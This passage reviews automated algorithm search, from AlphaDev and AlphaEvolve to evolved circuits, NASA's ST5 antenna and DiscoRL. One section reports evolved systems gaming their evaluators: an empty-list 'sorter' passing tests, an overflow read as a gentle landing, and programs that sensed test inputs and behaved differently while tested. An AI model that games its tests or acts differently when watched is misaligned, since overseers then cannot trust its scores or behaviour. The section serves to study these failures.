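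Mankowitz and colleagues translated the fixed-length routines into C++ and contributed them to libc++, a widely used standard library. They report improvements of up to 70% on lists of five numbers and about 1.7% on lists of more than 250,000. Saving a few instructions out of 46 can't explain a 70% gain. They attribute the gains partly to the swap move and partly to code without jumps, which ordinary sorting networks also provide, so some of the improvement was available without any search. For five numbers, they chose a 43-instruction program over the 42-instruction one because it led to more efficient C++.

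### Random mutation and brute force on the same task

Mankowitz and colleagues adapted the 2013 random-mutation method to sorting to see how much the learned search contributed. They tuned it extensively and gave it at least as much computing power and time as AlphaDev had. Starting from an empty program, it failed to find the shortest routine for any of the three fixed lengths. In the worst case it tried 31 trillion programs, while AlphaDev tried 12 million.

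The result changed when random mutation started from a nearly optimal sorting program (a warm start). It then matched AlphaDev on all three fixed lengths and used less computation. Comparing the methods by number of programs exaggerates AlphaDev's advantage, because making a random change takes far less computation than choosing an instruction with a neural network and a tree search.

AlphaDev did better on the variable-length routines, even when the mutation method had a warm start. Timing a program after every mutation would have taken too long, so the mutation method minimised program length and the researchers timed its correct programs at the end. The mutation method also tended to stay close to its starting program. The researchers trained AlphaDev's network to predict running times, so they had to time fewer than 0.002% of the programs AlphaDev generated.

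Mankowitz and colleagues also used brute force to prove that no program shorter than 17 instructions sorts three numbers, given the instructions they allowed. The search covered about 10^32 programs and took more than three days. Even at a trillion programs per second, a computer could test only about 2.6 × 10^17 in three days, so their pruning rules must have eliminated nearly all the programs without testing them individually. The method was infeasible for four numbers, so it couldn't show whether the 28- and 42-instruction programs for four and five numbers are also the shortest possible.

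In *Synthesis of Sorting Kernels* (2025), Ullrich and Hack returned to enumeration and found short sorting routines of this kind without a neural network. Their result weakens the case that finding programs this small requires learned guidance. AlphaDev is still good evidence that search can improve on expert code, but it is much weaker evidence that the search has to be elaborate.

### Strassen's seven products

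Matrix multiplication has a longer history of competition between people and machines. To multiply two 2×2 matrices A and B, the textbook method computes each of the four entries of the answer C from two products. For example, c11 = a11·b11 + a12·b21. That makes eight products in total. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven:

- m1 = (a11 + a22)(b11 + b22)
- m2 = (a21 + a22)·b11
- m3 = a11·(b12 − b22)
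- m4 = a22·(b21 − b11)
- m5 = (a11 + a12)·b22
- m6 = (a21 − a11)(b11 + b12)
- m7 = (a12 − a22)(b21 + b22)

The entries of the answer are sums and differences of these products:

- c11 = m1 + m4 − m5 + m7
- c12 = m3 + m5
- c21 = m2 + m4
- c22 = m1 − m2 + m3 + m6

For instance, m3 + m5 = a11·b12 − a11·b22 + a11·b22 + a12·b22. The two middle terms cancel, leaving a11·b12 + a12·b22, which equals c12.

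Strassen's method uses more additions than the textbook one, but it is faster for large matrices because the entries can themselves be matrices. The formulas still work in that case, even though the order of matrix multiplication matters, because they keep the factor from A on the left and the factor from B on the right. To multiply two 1,024×1,024 matrices, we can split each into four blocks, apply the seven formulas, and compute each block product the same way, for ten levels in all. This takes 7^10 (about 282 million) multiplications of single numbers instead of 8^10 (about 1.07 billion). For n×n matrices, the work grows as n^2.81 instead of n³.

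Strassen's method, applied twice, multiplies two 4×4 matrices with 7 × 7 = 49 products instead of the textbook 64. For decades, nobody found a scheme that used fewer products and could be applied to blocks in the same way.

### Splitting a tensor into simple pieces

To search for such schemes, researchers represent the problem as a three-dimensional table called a tensor. For 2×2 matrices, the table has 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 cells, with one axis for the entries of A, one for B and one for C. A cell contains a 1 if the product of its A entry and its B entry is one of the terms added to get its C entry, and a 0 otherwise. The table has eight ones, one for each product in the textbook method.

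Each product in a scheme contributes a simple pattern to the table. The scheme gives a weight to every entry of A, B and C, and the value in each cell is the product of its three weights. For example, m3 = a11·(b12 − b22) goes into both c12 and c22, so it puts numbers in four cells:

| A entry | B entry | C entry | From m3 | Wanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a11 | b12 | c12 | 1 | 1 |
| a11 | b22 | c12 | −1 | 0 |
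| a11 | b12 | c22 | 1 | 0 |
| a11 | b22 | c22 | −1 | 0 |

The other six products have to cancel the three unwanted values. A scheme with R products is correct exactly when its R patterns add up to the required table, and the smallest possible R is the tensor's rank. For 4×4 matrices, the table has 4,096 cells. A computer can check a proposed set of patterns against the table almost instantly, but finding a set that adds up to it is extremely hard.

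*Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (Fawzi, Balog and colleagues, 2022) turned this into a game for AlphaTensor, which came before AlphaDev and also builds on AlphaZero. The player starts with the full table and subtracts a pattern of its choice on each move, aiming to reach a table of zeros. It loses one point per move, and loses more if the table isn't all zeros when the game ends. The number of moves in a game that reaches all zeros is the number of products in the scheme.

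There are usually more than 10^12 possible moves, so the neural network picks a sample of them for the tree search to examine. Splitting a table into patterns is hard, so the researchers created training data by adding random patterns together, which gave them as many tables with known solutions as they wanted. Training on both these examples and the real problem worked much better than training on either alone.

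AlphaTensor found a scheme for multiplying 4×4 matrices with 47 products, but only for arithmetic modulo 2. The only numbers in this system are 0 and 1, and 1 + 1 = 0. If two patterns both leave an unwanted 1 in the same cell, the 1s cancel, whereas in ordinary arithmetic they would add up to 2. A scheme that works modulo 2 can therefore fail for ordinary numbers.

In ordinary arithmetic, AlphaTensor found more than 14,000 different ways to multiply 4×4 matrices with 49 products, but none with fewer. Previously, people had known only the 49-product scheme based on Strassen's algorithm. AlphaTensor also multiplied a 4×5 matrix by a 5×5 matrix with 76 products, down from 80.

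### Random walks on flip graphs

AlphaTensor cut the number of products used to multiply 5×5 matrices modulo 2 from 98 to 96. The mathematicians Kauers and Moosbauer soon announced a scheme with 95, which they found with a much simpler method. *Flip Graphs for Matrix Multiplication* (Kauers and Moosbauer, 2022) explains the method, which takes a random walk through correct schemes.

The basic move is a "flip", which rewrites two products that share a factor. The textbook method for 2×2 matrices includes these two:

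- a11·b11, which goes into c11
- a11·b12, which goes into c12

A flip replaces them with:

- a11·(b11 + b12), which goes into c11
- a11·b12, which goes into c12 with a plus sign and into c11 with a minus sign

The answer is the same, because the extra a11·b12 in c11 cancels. The number of products is also the same, but the scheme has changed. After many flips, it may contain a redundant product. Suppose it contains a·p, a·q and a·(p + q). The last is the sum of the other two, so we can drop it and add the other two wherever it appeared. Kauers and Moosbauer call this step a reduction. They treat every correct scheme as a point in a graph, with the points connected by flips and reductions.

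A random walk can start from the textbook method. By making enough random flips, Kauers and Moosbauer matched the lowest known number of multiplications for every combination of matrix sizes up to 5, and lowered it in four cases.

The method chooses its moves crudely, but its search space is well designed. A flip always turns a correct scheme into another correct scheme, so the evaluator only has to count products. AlphaDev's rival, by contrast, had to get through vast numbers of programs that do not sort. Knowledge of algebra went into designing the flips, which made guidance from a neural network unnecessary.

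*Faster Algorithms for Structured Matrix Multiplication via Flip Graph Search* (2025) describes a typical search method, applied to matrices with special structure. The search keeps a pool of 10,000 schemes, picks one at random and makes up to a million random flips, stopping early if the number of products falls. After 50,000 flips without progress, it temporarily adds a product to get unstuck. The pool matters because only some schemes lead to better ones.

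Researchers have also built more knowledge into the walks. In *Flip Graphs with Symmetry and New Matrix Multiplication Schemes*, Moosbauer and Poole (2025) considered only schemes with certain symmetries, which makes the search space much smaller, and found a scheme that multiplies 5×5 matrices using 93 products.

### AlphaEvolve's search for a search program

AlphaTensor and flip graphs both search for schemes directly. AlphaEvolve instead searches for a program that is good at finding schemes. According to Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, each round of its main loop works as follows:

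1. The system picks a program from its database to modify, plus a few others as inspiration.
2. It puts these into a prompt, together with their scores and instructions from the user.
3. A language model writes changes to the chosen program.
4. The evaluator runs the changed program and scores it.
5. The system stores the new program and its score in the database.

The database keeps a varied set of good programs, because a search that always builds on the current best one can easily get stuck. Most of the changes came from a fast language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, with occasional suggestions from a stronger one, Gemini 2.0 Pro. To save computing time, the evaluator can test new programs on easy cases first and discard those that do badly. Google also uses AlphaEvolve to improve its own data centres and chips.

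For matrix multiplication, the researchers supplied a simple program that uses gradient descent. It starts with a fixed number of random patterns and repeatedly adjusts their weights to bring their sum closer to the required table. For 4×4 matrices, each pattern has 16 weights for each of the three matrices, or 48 in total, so a scheme with 48 patterns has 2,304 weights to adjust. Gradient descent usually gets stuck or reaches only an approximate answer, so the evaluator rounded each weight to a whole or half number to make the scheme exact.

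Each program's score combined the smallest number of products it reached with the fraction of random starts that reached it. A program could therefore improve its score by reaching that number more often, even before it set a new record. Simon's burglar got similar partial feedback from dials that clicked when turned to the correct setting.

AlphaEvolve changed the starting program extensively. One sequence of 15 changes added random noise to help the search explore, a penalty for very large weights, and another that pulled the weights toward whole and half numbers. These are familiar machine learning techniques that a researcher could have tried by hand, but it is hard to find a combination that works.

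The evolved programs reduced the lowest known number of multiplications for 14 combinations of matrix sizes. The most famous result is a method for multiplying 4×4 matrices with 48 multiplications, using complex numbers (numbers that include the square root of −1). Earlier methods that needed fewer than 49 either worked only in special systems such as arithmetic modulo 2, or couldn't be applied to blocks of larger matrices and so didn't speed up their multiplication.

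The number system matters a great deal in comparing the 4×4 results:

| Method | Products | Where it works |
|---|---|---|
| Strassen's method applied twice (1969) | 49 | Any number system |
| AlphaTensor (2022) | 47 | Arithmetic modulo 2 |
| AlphaEvolve (2025) | 48 | Complex numbers |
| Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025) | 48 | Any system that allows division by 2 |

AlphaEvolve's scheme also works for real matrices, but its products involve complex numbers. Multiplying two complex numbers takes at least three real multiplications, so the scheme did not directly reduce the number of multiplications needed for real matrices. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic produced a version that needs no complex numbers. A catalogue at the University of Lille lists 64 symmetries of this version, each of which only rearranges its products.

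Researchers have also combined the two kinds of search. *Exploring the Meta Flip Graph for Matrix Multiplication* (2025) started random walks from AlphaEvolve's schemes, including schemes for other matrix sizes. Such walks lowered the number of products used to multiply a 2×6 matrix by a 6×7 matrix from 67 to 66.

### What people did with the 48-product scheme

Counting only products leaves out additions, which also take time. Dumas, Pernet and colleagues (2026), in *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice*, report that the first published program for the version without complex numbers needed 315 additions, subtractions and multiplications by constants on top of its 48 products. They reduced this to 204 by using known mathematical symmetries to turn the scheme into equivalent ones with simpler formulas, then using random search to find shared calculations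 that the program needs to do only once.

Their figures make it possible to estimate when the 48-product scheme overtakes an improved version of Strassen's method. For n×n matrices, the total number of operations is roughly:

- 10.84 × n^2.7925 with the original 315 extra operations
- 7.375 × n^2.7925 with 204 extra operations
- 6 × n^2.8074 with the improved Strassen method

With 315 extra operations, the new scheme would be an improvement only for matrices with more than about 10^17 rows, far too large for any computer to store. With 204, the threshold falls to about a million rows. Other versions by Dumas and colleagues lower it further by first converting the matrices into a different form. The number of products was a proxy for speed, and AlphaEvolve's reduction in that number had little practical value until people had done this further work.

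AlphaEvolve's 48-product scheme belongs to an infinite family of related schemes, and *Certified local rank and uniqueness barriers for a 48-term matrix-multiplication decomposition* (2026) proves that no two products in any of these schemes share a factor. A flip requires a shared factor, so no flip leads out of these schemes, and because flips are reversible, none leads in from another 48-product scheme. A random walk could reach one only by dropping a product from a larger scheme. This helps explain why random walks had missed the scheme that AlphaEvolve found.

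Nobody has found a scheme that multiplies 4×4 complex matrices with 47 products. Epoch AI's *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor* lists finding one as an open problem and describes 48 as unlikely to be the minimum. It also warns that someone might solve the problem with more computing power alone, without any mathematical insight.

### What these cases can establish

One correct scheme with 48 products proves that 49 was not the minimum, no matter how many attempts failed before it, because anyone can check the scheme. Case reports are therefore strong evidence that better algorithms exist and that search can find them.

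The sorting and matrix multiplication results are weak evidence of how often search beats designed algorithms. Researchers are more likely to publish successes than failures, and they tend to choose problems that suit their method. Candidate programs for sorting and small matrix multiplication are short and can be tested quickly and exactly, which is not true of most practical problems. The paper by Novikov and colleagues is more informative than most because it reports results for more than 50 mathematical problems. AlphaEvolve matched the best known result on about 75% of them and improved on it in about 20%. But Novikov and colleagues chose the problems themselves, and the figures compare AlphaEvolve with the best previous results from any method, many of which also came from computer search.

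Failures can also be hard to interpret, because a search may fail when it is too weak or when there is nothing better to find. AlphaTensor and AlphaEvolve both failed to beat the 23-product scheme for 3×3 matrices that Julian Laderman published in 1976. Tomar (2026), in *The rank of 3x3 matrix multiplication over F2 is 23*, proved that no scheme with fewer products exists modulo 2. This also rules out smaller schemes whose weights are all whole numbers, because reducing one modulo 2 would give a scheme that works there. Tomar mathematically narrowed the possibilities to 75,327,600 partial schemes and had a computer rule out every one, with the proof assistant Lean checking the results. For schemes that allow fractions, the minimum is still known only to be between 19 and 23.

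The largest recent advance in matrix multiplication came from a proof rather than a search through small schemes. The long-run speed of a method is measured by its exponent, the power of n at which the work grows for n × n matrices. Strassen's method has an exponent of about 2.81, the 48-product scheme about 2.79, and by 2022 mathematicians had reached about 2.372 by other methods. In 2026 an AI-written proof from OpenAI lowered this to 9/4, or 2.25. *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) presents the argument that this exponent is achievable. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) reports that OpenAI followed this in November with a 111-page paper arguing that 9/4 is the lowest possible exponent. A computer has checked only part of that second proof.

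## Evolved circuits and antennas

A computer can check a sorting program or a multiplication scheme exactly, but scoring a circuit or an antenna requires measuring a real device or simulating one, so the score depends on the measurement conditions or the simulator's accuracy. The most famous evolved circuits and antennas date from the 1990s and 2000s, and popular accounts of them tend to exaggerate.

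### Thompson's tone detector

In 1996 Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex used evolutionary search to configure a chip to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. The chip was a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a grid of small logic cells whose functions and connections can be set by writing bits into the chip's memory. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes a search limited to a 10 × 10 corner of the grid. Each cell had 18 bits of settings, so each candidate circuit was a string of 1,800 bits, and there were about 10^542 possible candidates.

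The task is trivial for a circuit with a clock or a few external components that take a known time to charge, but Thompson allowed neither. Each cell passes on a signal within a few nanoseconds, while the tones repeat every millisecond or tenth of a millisecond, so the circuit had to produce slow behaviour from very fast parts. Many people thought this was impossible.

The search started with 50 random strings. A PC loaded each one onto the real chip, played it ten half-second bursts of the two tones in random order, and measured the average output voltage during each burst. The score was essentially the difference between the averages for the two tones. The best string went into the next generation unchanged, and the PC made the other 49 by combining and mutating strings that had scored well. At five seconds per test, 5,000 generations of 50 strings take about two weeks. Thompson worked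 on another project while the search ran.

In earlier experiments, Thompson checked only whether the output was above or below the voltage that counts as a logical 1, and the search failed. A score based on average voltage reflected partial progress. Thompson also had to calibrate this score so that a circuit that merely connected its input to its output got zero, because the search otherwise got stuck on such circuits.

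| Generation | Output of the best circuit |
|---|---|
| First | A constant 5 volts, whatever the input |
| 220 | Roughly a copy of the input |
| 1,100 | A nearly steady 5 volts for the low tone only |
| 1,400 | Mostly high for the low tone and mostly low for the high tone, with strange waveforms |
| 2,800 | Low for the low tone and high for the high tone, with rapid glitches |
| 4,100 | No visible errors |

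Thompson writes that the intermediate waveforms would look absurd to a digital designer. An FPGA's logic cells are groups of transistors that amplify strongly. Engineers get reliable ones and zeros from them by following rules such as letting signals go around a feedback loop only on clock ticks. Thompson's score did not enforce these rules, and the final circuit was full of unclocked feedback loops.

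### What the circuit depended on

To find out which cells mattered, Thompson wrote a program that froze the outputs of randomly chosen cells at a constant value and kept each change that did no harm. Only 32 cells had to stay active. (Some accounts give the number as 100, but that is how many cells were available to the search.)

A few of the 32 cells had no chain of connections leading to the output. When Thompson froze one of those in the top-left corner, the circuit produced only stray pulses or a small delay. Freezing one in the bottom-right corner severely disrupted the circuit, even though that cell's output wasn't connected to anything. Thompson suspected that these cells affected their neighbours through the power supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling. The popular version of the story, in which disabling any one of them breaks the circuit, exaggerates his results.

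The circuit was somewhat sensitive to temperature. It worked perfectly over the range of about 10°C that the chip had experienced during the search. Thompson then heated the chip to 43°C with a light bulb and cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows on a cool evening. At each extreme, the output for one of the tones was wrong a small fraction of the time.

Thompson also moved the final population to a different part of the same chip. The best circuit's score fell by about 7%, but another member of the population came within 0.1% of a perfect score, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. The circuit also performed worse on another chip of the same model, but the claim that it worked on only one chip in the world is an exaggeration.

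Gordon and Bentley report in *On Evolvable Hardware* that Thompson later continued the search on five FPGAs held at the limits of a range of conditions, including temperature and power supply. Some robustness evolved in four of five cases, so the fragility came partly from testing under too few conditions.

Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, found more severe fragility on a modern FPGA. They evolved a circuit that produces regular pulses, although its frequency was unsteady even on the original chip. On three other chips of the same model, the circuit gave no output on two and ran at a completely different frequency on the third. A hand-designed unclocked oscillator, by contrast, ran on all four chips they tried, at frequencies within about 6% of each other. The samples are tiny and the two circuits are different, but the results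 suggest that variation between chips is a much bigger problem for a circuit that evolved on only one chip.

Thompson's experiment shows that search can find a working circuit outside the space that engineers normally consider. It is weaker evidence that search beats design, because no engineer attempted the task under the same restrictions. Thompson thought a human designer would need significantly more silicon, but conceded that a "genius" designer might prove him wrong.

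### An oscillator that became a radio

In *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, Bird and Layzell describe a search for an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steadily alternating signal. Layzell wanted a frequency of 25 kHz from ten transistors and no capacitors, which normally provide the timing. Programmable switches connected the transistors, and the search chose the switch settings.

Random networks of transistors almost never oscillate, so a score based only on proper oscillation could not guide the search. Layzell therefore also rewarded a strong output signal, even if it was just noise. Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1% of the target frequency.

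Some other circuits scored well without oscillating stably. They had apparently amplified radio signals from nearby PCs, and these signals were steady enough during each two-millisecond test to earn a good score. The tracks on the circuit board acted as an aerial, and an open switch provided the very high resistance that a receiver needs. In Salon's *When machines breed* (2004), Layzell described the reaction as "a mixture of respect and humor".

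Even the real oscillators depended on their exact components and surroundings. Replacing the transistors with nominally identical ones changed the frequency by as much as 30%. Some oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench, apparently because of tiny disturbances in the power supply. In earlier experiments, some circuits worked only while an oscilloscope was connected, because current flowed to ground through it.

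### NASA's ST5 antenna

NASA's Space Technology 5 mission (ST5) consisted of three satellites, each about half a metre across, with one antenna on top and another on the bottom. The mission's managers had hired a contractor to design the antenna by conventional methods. Linden, Hornby and colleagues evolved an alternative in a simulator.

Each antenna's shape came from a short program for bending wire. One instruction adds a straight piece of a given length, and three others rotate the building direction around the x, y or z axis. For example, a program might add 1 cm of wire, turn 30 degrees and add another 2 cm. The search altered these programs, and the simulator calculated how the resulting antennas would perform. In the first version, a program described one arm, and the software made three rotated copies of it to complete the antenna.

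The score multiplied three penalties, so lower was better:

- The first measured how much of the signal bounced back at the antenna instead of passing through it. This penalty stopped falling once the reflection was comfortably below the mission's limit.
- The second measured how far the antenna's gain, its signal strength in a given direction, fell short of a target. The simulator sampled the gain every five degrees.
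- The third counted the directions in which the gain was below the minimum acceptable level.

The first antenna met the original requirements, but NASA then changed the satellites' orbit, which meant they also needed coverage straight above the antenna. A design with four identical arms has a blind spot there because of its symmetry, so no design in the old search space could have worked. The researchers switched to a single arm. They also ruled out branching wires, which had been hard to build accurately, and replaced the third penalty with one for uneven gain, because the satellites spin. The search then produced a new antenna in less than a month, and it flew on March 22, 2006. *Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas* describes the ST5 antennas as the first computer-evolved hardware in space.

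On a model of the satellite, two of the contractor's antennas achieved 38% efficiency, two evolved antennas achieved 93%, and one of each achieved 80%. The evolved antenna took about three person-months to design and build, compared with about five for the contractor's, and it needed no separate circuit to adjust the phase of the signal.

This is better evidence against conventional design than Thompson's chip, because both antennas were meant for the same mission and the researchers measured them on the same model. But the comparison includes only one contractor's design. The signal patterns that Linden and colleagues publish for the comparison were also measured on a different evolved antenna from the one that flew, so the efficiency figures may not describe the flight antenna. And both times, engineers who knew a lot about antennas chose the search space.

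### Why the same freedom brings performance and fragility

An engineer would need equations for the electrical and electromagnetic interactions of every piece of metal and silicon in Thompson's circuit to design it on paper. Thompson explains that because this is impractical, engineers divide a circuit into parts, restrict how the parts can interact, and then treat each part as a unit in a larger system. This is close to Flint's account of design. The restrictions exclude any effect the engineers can't model, including some useful ones.

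A search that ignores the restrictions can use those effects. But many of them are hard to model because they depend on details that vary from one chip or room to another. If a detail stays the same throughout testing, a circuit can depend on it without lowering its score. In these experiments, such details included the chip, the temperature, the oscilloscope and the soldering iron.

AlphaDev's swap move also crossed a boundary that designers respect, but this didn't make the program less reliable, because a computer can test a short sorting program exhaustively. Nobody can test a circuit on every chip at every temperature, but testing it in more varied conditions helps. For example, Garvie, Flascher and colleagues evolved circuits that worked in several areas of a chip instead of just one (*Evolved Transistor Array Robot Controllers*). However, the search can then no longer use effects specific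 to one area.

Simulators remove the dependence on a particular device, because a search can't use an effect that the simulator leaves out, but it can use effects that exist only in the simulator. Gordon and Bentley report that John Koza and colleagues evolved many circuits in a standard simulator but couldn't build them, because of unrealistic behaviour such as extremely high currents. The ST5 antenna avoided this problem because it was a bent wire, which people can simulate accurately. The researchers also confirmed its performance in a test chamber before launch.

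### Satisfying the evaluator and nothing else

Koza's circuits and Layzell's radio scored well without doing what the experimenters wanted. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2020) collects many similar stories from researchers.

Robert Feldt was evolving a controller for the brakes that stop aircraft landing on a carrier. The search found nearly perfect solutions suspiciously quickly. They produced forces so large that the number overflowed the computer's memory and was sometimes recorded as zero. The simulator treated this as an extremely gentle landing, although the real force would have been disastrous.

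Another story concerns GenProg, which repairs faulty programs by evolutionary search. The tests for a broken sorting program checked whether the numbers in its output were in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which passed the tests because it had no numbers out of order. The researchers had left out the requirement that the output contain the same numbers as the input, probably because a human programmer wouldn't need to be told.

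One such story is enough to prove that a perfect score can go with a useless result. But we can't tell from the collection how often this happens, because researchers contributed surprising or funny stories and nobody counted the uneventful runs. It also leaves out every case in which nobody noticed the problem. Layzell's 20 runs are better evidence of frequency, since half of them are known to have produced real oscillators, but they involve only one task and one scoring rule.

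Fixing the evaluator doesn't always solve the problem either. Charles Ofria, who studied self-copying computer programs, wanted to prevent mutations from making them copy faster. He tested each mutant in a separate environment and removed it if it copied faster than its parent. The programs got faster anyway, because some had evolved to stop copying when they received the test's inputs. Ofria then made the test inputs resemble those in the main environment. Programs then evolved that used their speed-up only some of the time, at random, so some passed the test by luck and copied faster in the main environment.

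## Reinforcement learning rules learned instead of written

Thompson could score a circuit in five seconds. Scoring a learning algorithm means using it to train an agent or a network from scratch, usually several times, so testing each candidate takes a lot of computation. People have still used search to find new reinforcement learning algorithms, and some of these have beaten the best hand-designed ones.

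In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent acts in an environment, such as a video game, and receives rewards, such as points. A neural network turns what the agent observes into a policy, which gives a probability for each available action. The update rule determines how the network's weights change after the agent sees the results of its actions.

### The ideas that people designed

Rewards often arrive long after the actions that earned them. A chess player who loses on move 40 may have made the fatal mistake on move 12. The main solution people have designed is the value estimate, a prediction of how much reward will follow from a situation or an action. A discount factor usually makes rewards further in the future count for less.

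An agent doesn't have to wait for the end of the game to improve its value estimates. It can correct each estimate using the next one, which is called bootstrapping. Suppose an agent estimates that an action is worth 5. It takes the action, gets 1 point, and estimates that the best action in the new situation is worth 8. With a discount factor of 0.9, the new evidence suggests that the first action was worth 1 + 0.9 × 8 = 8.2, so the agent should raise its estimate. This is temporal-difference learning. DQN, a rule that DeepMind introduced for Atari games, trains the network to reduce the square of the gap:

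loss = (Q(s, a) − (r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)))²

Here Q(s, a) is the estimated value of action a in situation s, r is the reward, γ is the discount factor, and the maximum covers all actions a′ in the next situation s′.

The maximum introduces selection bias, so the estimates tend to be too high. A later rule, Double DQN, reduces this error.

Actor-critic rules, such as A2C and PPO, adjust the policy more directly. They make an action more likely if it turned out better than the value estimate. *disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025) describes the human design of such rules as laborious trial and error guided by experiments, theory and intuition, much as Hoos describes expert design in general.

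### Early searches for learning rules

In 2020, AutoML-Zero evolved complete machine learning algorithms from basic mathematical operations. *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Co-Reyes, Miao and colleagues, 2021) applied similar ideas to reinforcement learning, but added neural networks as ready-made building blocks. Each candidate was a loss formula built from at most 20 operations. The search repeatedly picked 25 formulas at random from a population of 300, altered the best of them, and discarded the oldest formula in the population.

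Two shortcuts made the search feasible. The software ran each new formula on ten random inputs, and if the outputs matched those of an earlier formula, it reused that formula's score. It also tested each new formula on balancing a pole on a cart, and only formulas that did well went on to harder tasks. The search evaluated about 20,000 formulas in three days on 300 processors.

The search rediscovered temporal-difference learning when it started from random formulas, but it was more productive when it started from DQN's formula, which people had already designed. It then found two new rules that outperformed DQN, including on Atari games it had not used for scoring. Co-Reyes and colleagues found that both rules resembled recent human proposals for dealing with overestimated values.

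*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh et al., 2020) replaced the formula with a neural network. The agents produced 30 extra numbers for each situation. The researchers didn't specify what these numbers should mean, so training determined how the learned rule, called Learned Policy Gradient, used them. After training on grid worlds and similar toy problems, the rule beat A2C on most of them. The numbers came to work much like value estimates, with high values near rewards spreading to neighbouring squares. A version that used ordinary value estimates instead did much worse.

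The rule also achieved what Oh and colleagues call "non-trivial performance" on Atari, although its training included no Atari games. It could transfer partly because it received only rewards, the probabilities of the chosen actions, the agent's predictions and a few other signals that exist in any environment, and never the agent's observations.

### How DiscoRL works

DiscoRL, which Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2025, is a much larger version of this approach. It works as follows:

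1. Each agent produces a policy and two sets of predictions with no preset meaning. One set describes the current situation, and the other describes each available action. The agent also makes some conventional predictions, including action values.
2. A second neural network, the meta-network, processes a short stretch of the agent's experience, from the last step back to the first. Its inputs are the agent's outputs, the rewards, and whether the episode ended.
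3. The meta-network produces targets for the policy and for the predictions without preset meanings.
4. The agent's weights change to bring its outputs closer to the targets.
5. After several such updates, the system estimates how a small change to each weight in the meta-network would have affected the agents' rewards, and adjusts those weights accordingly.

The meta-network is the update rule. Its weights start out random, so its targets are useless at first. A population of agents, each in its own environment, shares the meta-network, and it improves with their combined experience. After discovery, its weights stay fixed and it can train new agents.

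Step 5 relies on the chain rule from calculus. Suppose a rule has one adjustable number, the step size, and an agent has one weight. The weight is 1, the step size is 0.1, and the update adds the step size times 2, so the new weight is 1.2. If the agent's reward near that point rises by 3 for each unit of weight, then raising the step size by 0.01 would raise the new weight by 0.02 and the reward by 0.06. The step size should go up. DiscoRL does this calculation for all the weights in the meta-network and traces the effects back through a series of updates.

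DiscoRL is still a form of search, but it is guided by gradients, which give a direction of change for every weight. Co-Reyes and colleagues got only one score from each formula they tested, and the score didn't show what to change. DiscoRL's success is therefore evidence for automated search guided by gradients, but little evidence of how far random variation would have got in the same space.

### Atari scores, transfer and cost

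The first rule, Disco57, came from the 57 games in a standard Atari benchmark. According to *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), a summary of the *Nature* paper, it scored 13.86 on those games, on a scale where random play scores 0 and a human player scores 1. This is the average of the middle half of the scores, so a few extreme games can't dominate it. Disco57 outperformed the published hand-designed rules, including strong actor-critic rules and ones that plan with a model of the game. It was also more efficient in running time than MuZero, a leading planning system from DeepMind.

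The search had used the same 57 games to improve the rule, so the Atari result alone could reflect overfitting. The results on other games are more convincing:

- On ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels, Disco57 beat the published methods in the comparison.
- On Crafter, a survival game, its performance was competitive.
- On NetHack, a complex dungeon game, it reached third place on the leaderboard of a 2021 competition without rewards or subtasks designed specially for the game.

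A second rule, Disco103, was learned on Atari, ProcGen and DMLab-30, a set of three-dimensional tasks. It performed about as well as Disco57 on Atari and better on every other benchmark in the main comparison. It reached human level on Crafter and came close to MuZero on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. The search used neither Crafter nor Sokoban, so these results can't come from tuning the rule to those games.

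More varied training probably helped, but Disco103 also had more agents (206 instead of 128) and more computing power. Discovering Disco57 took 1,024 cores of Google's TPUv3 chips for 64 hours, or about 66,000 core-hours. Disco103 took 2,048 cores for 60 hours, or about 123,000 core-hours. Comparing these two rules alone doesn't separate the effect of variety from that of scale.

The search found its best Atari rule after about 600 million steps per game, which the summary equates to three full experiments on each game. By that measure the search was efficient, since human researchers usually run far more experiments to develop a new rule. But the count doesn't include the human work on DiscoRL itself, which built on years of earlier attempts.

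### Disco103 in other people's experiments

Google DeepMind released Disco103, which let outsiders test it. *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026) compares it with DQN on six tasks, with five agents trained per method on each task. The table shows the agents' average scores, where higher is better.

| Task | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.6 | 9.2 |
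| Space Invaders | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 441 | 389 |

Disco103 won on only two tasks, and its lead on Seaquest is small compared with the variation between agents. This doesn't contradict the *Nature* results, because Gaspard used small networks that received a short list of numbers instead of images, and trained them for 4 million steps, while the agents in DiscoRL's Atari evaluation trained for 200 million. But Gaspard's results show that a rule with an excellent average on large benchmarks may do worse on a small problem than a much older designed rule.

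Gaspard's main experiment tested whether the training games need human designers. It used the DiscoRL method to learn a new rule from 16 games whose workings and rewards came from random neural networks. The new rule beat the untrained one on all 26 games in the study, but DQN beat it on most of them. The search was far smaller than DiscoRL's, so the rule's losses to DQN don't show that training on random games can't work.

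In *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, Luo and Li (2026) applied Disco103 to tasks where two or more agents learn together, which its training had not included. They compared it with MAPPO, a version of PPO for teams. In a navigation task, MAPPO was ahead after short training, but Disco103 overtook it when training lasted eight times longer. In a cooking game, MAPPO did well with the partner it had trained with but scored 3.0 with unfamiliar partners, while Disco103 scored 10.0.

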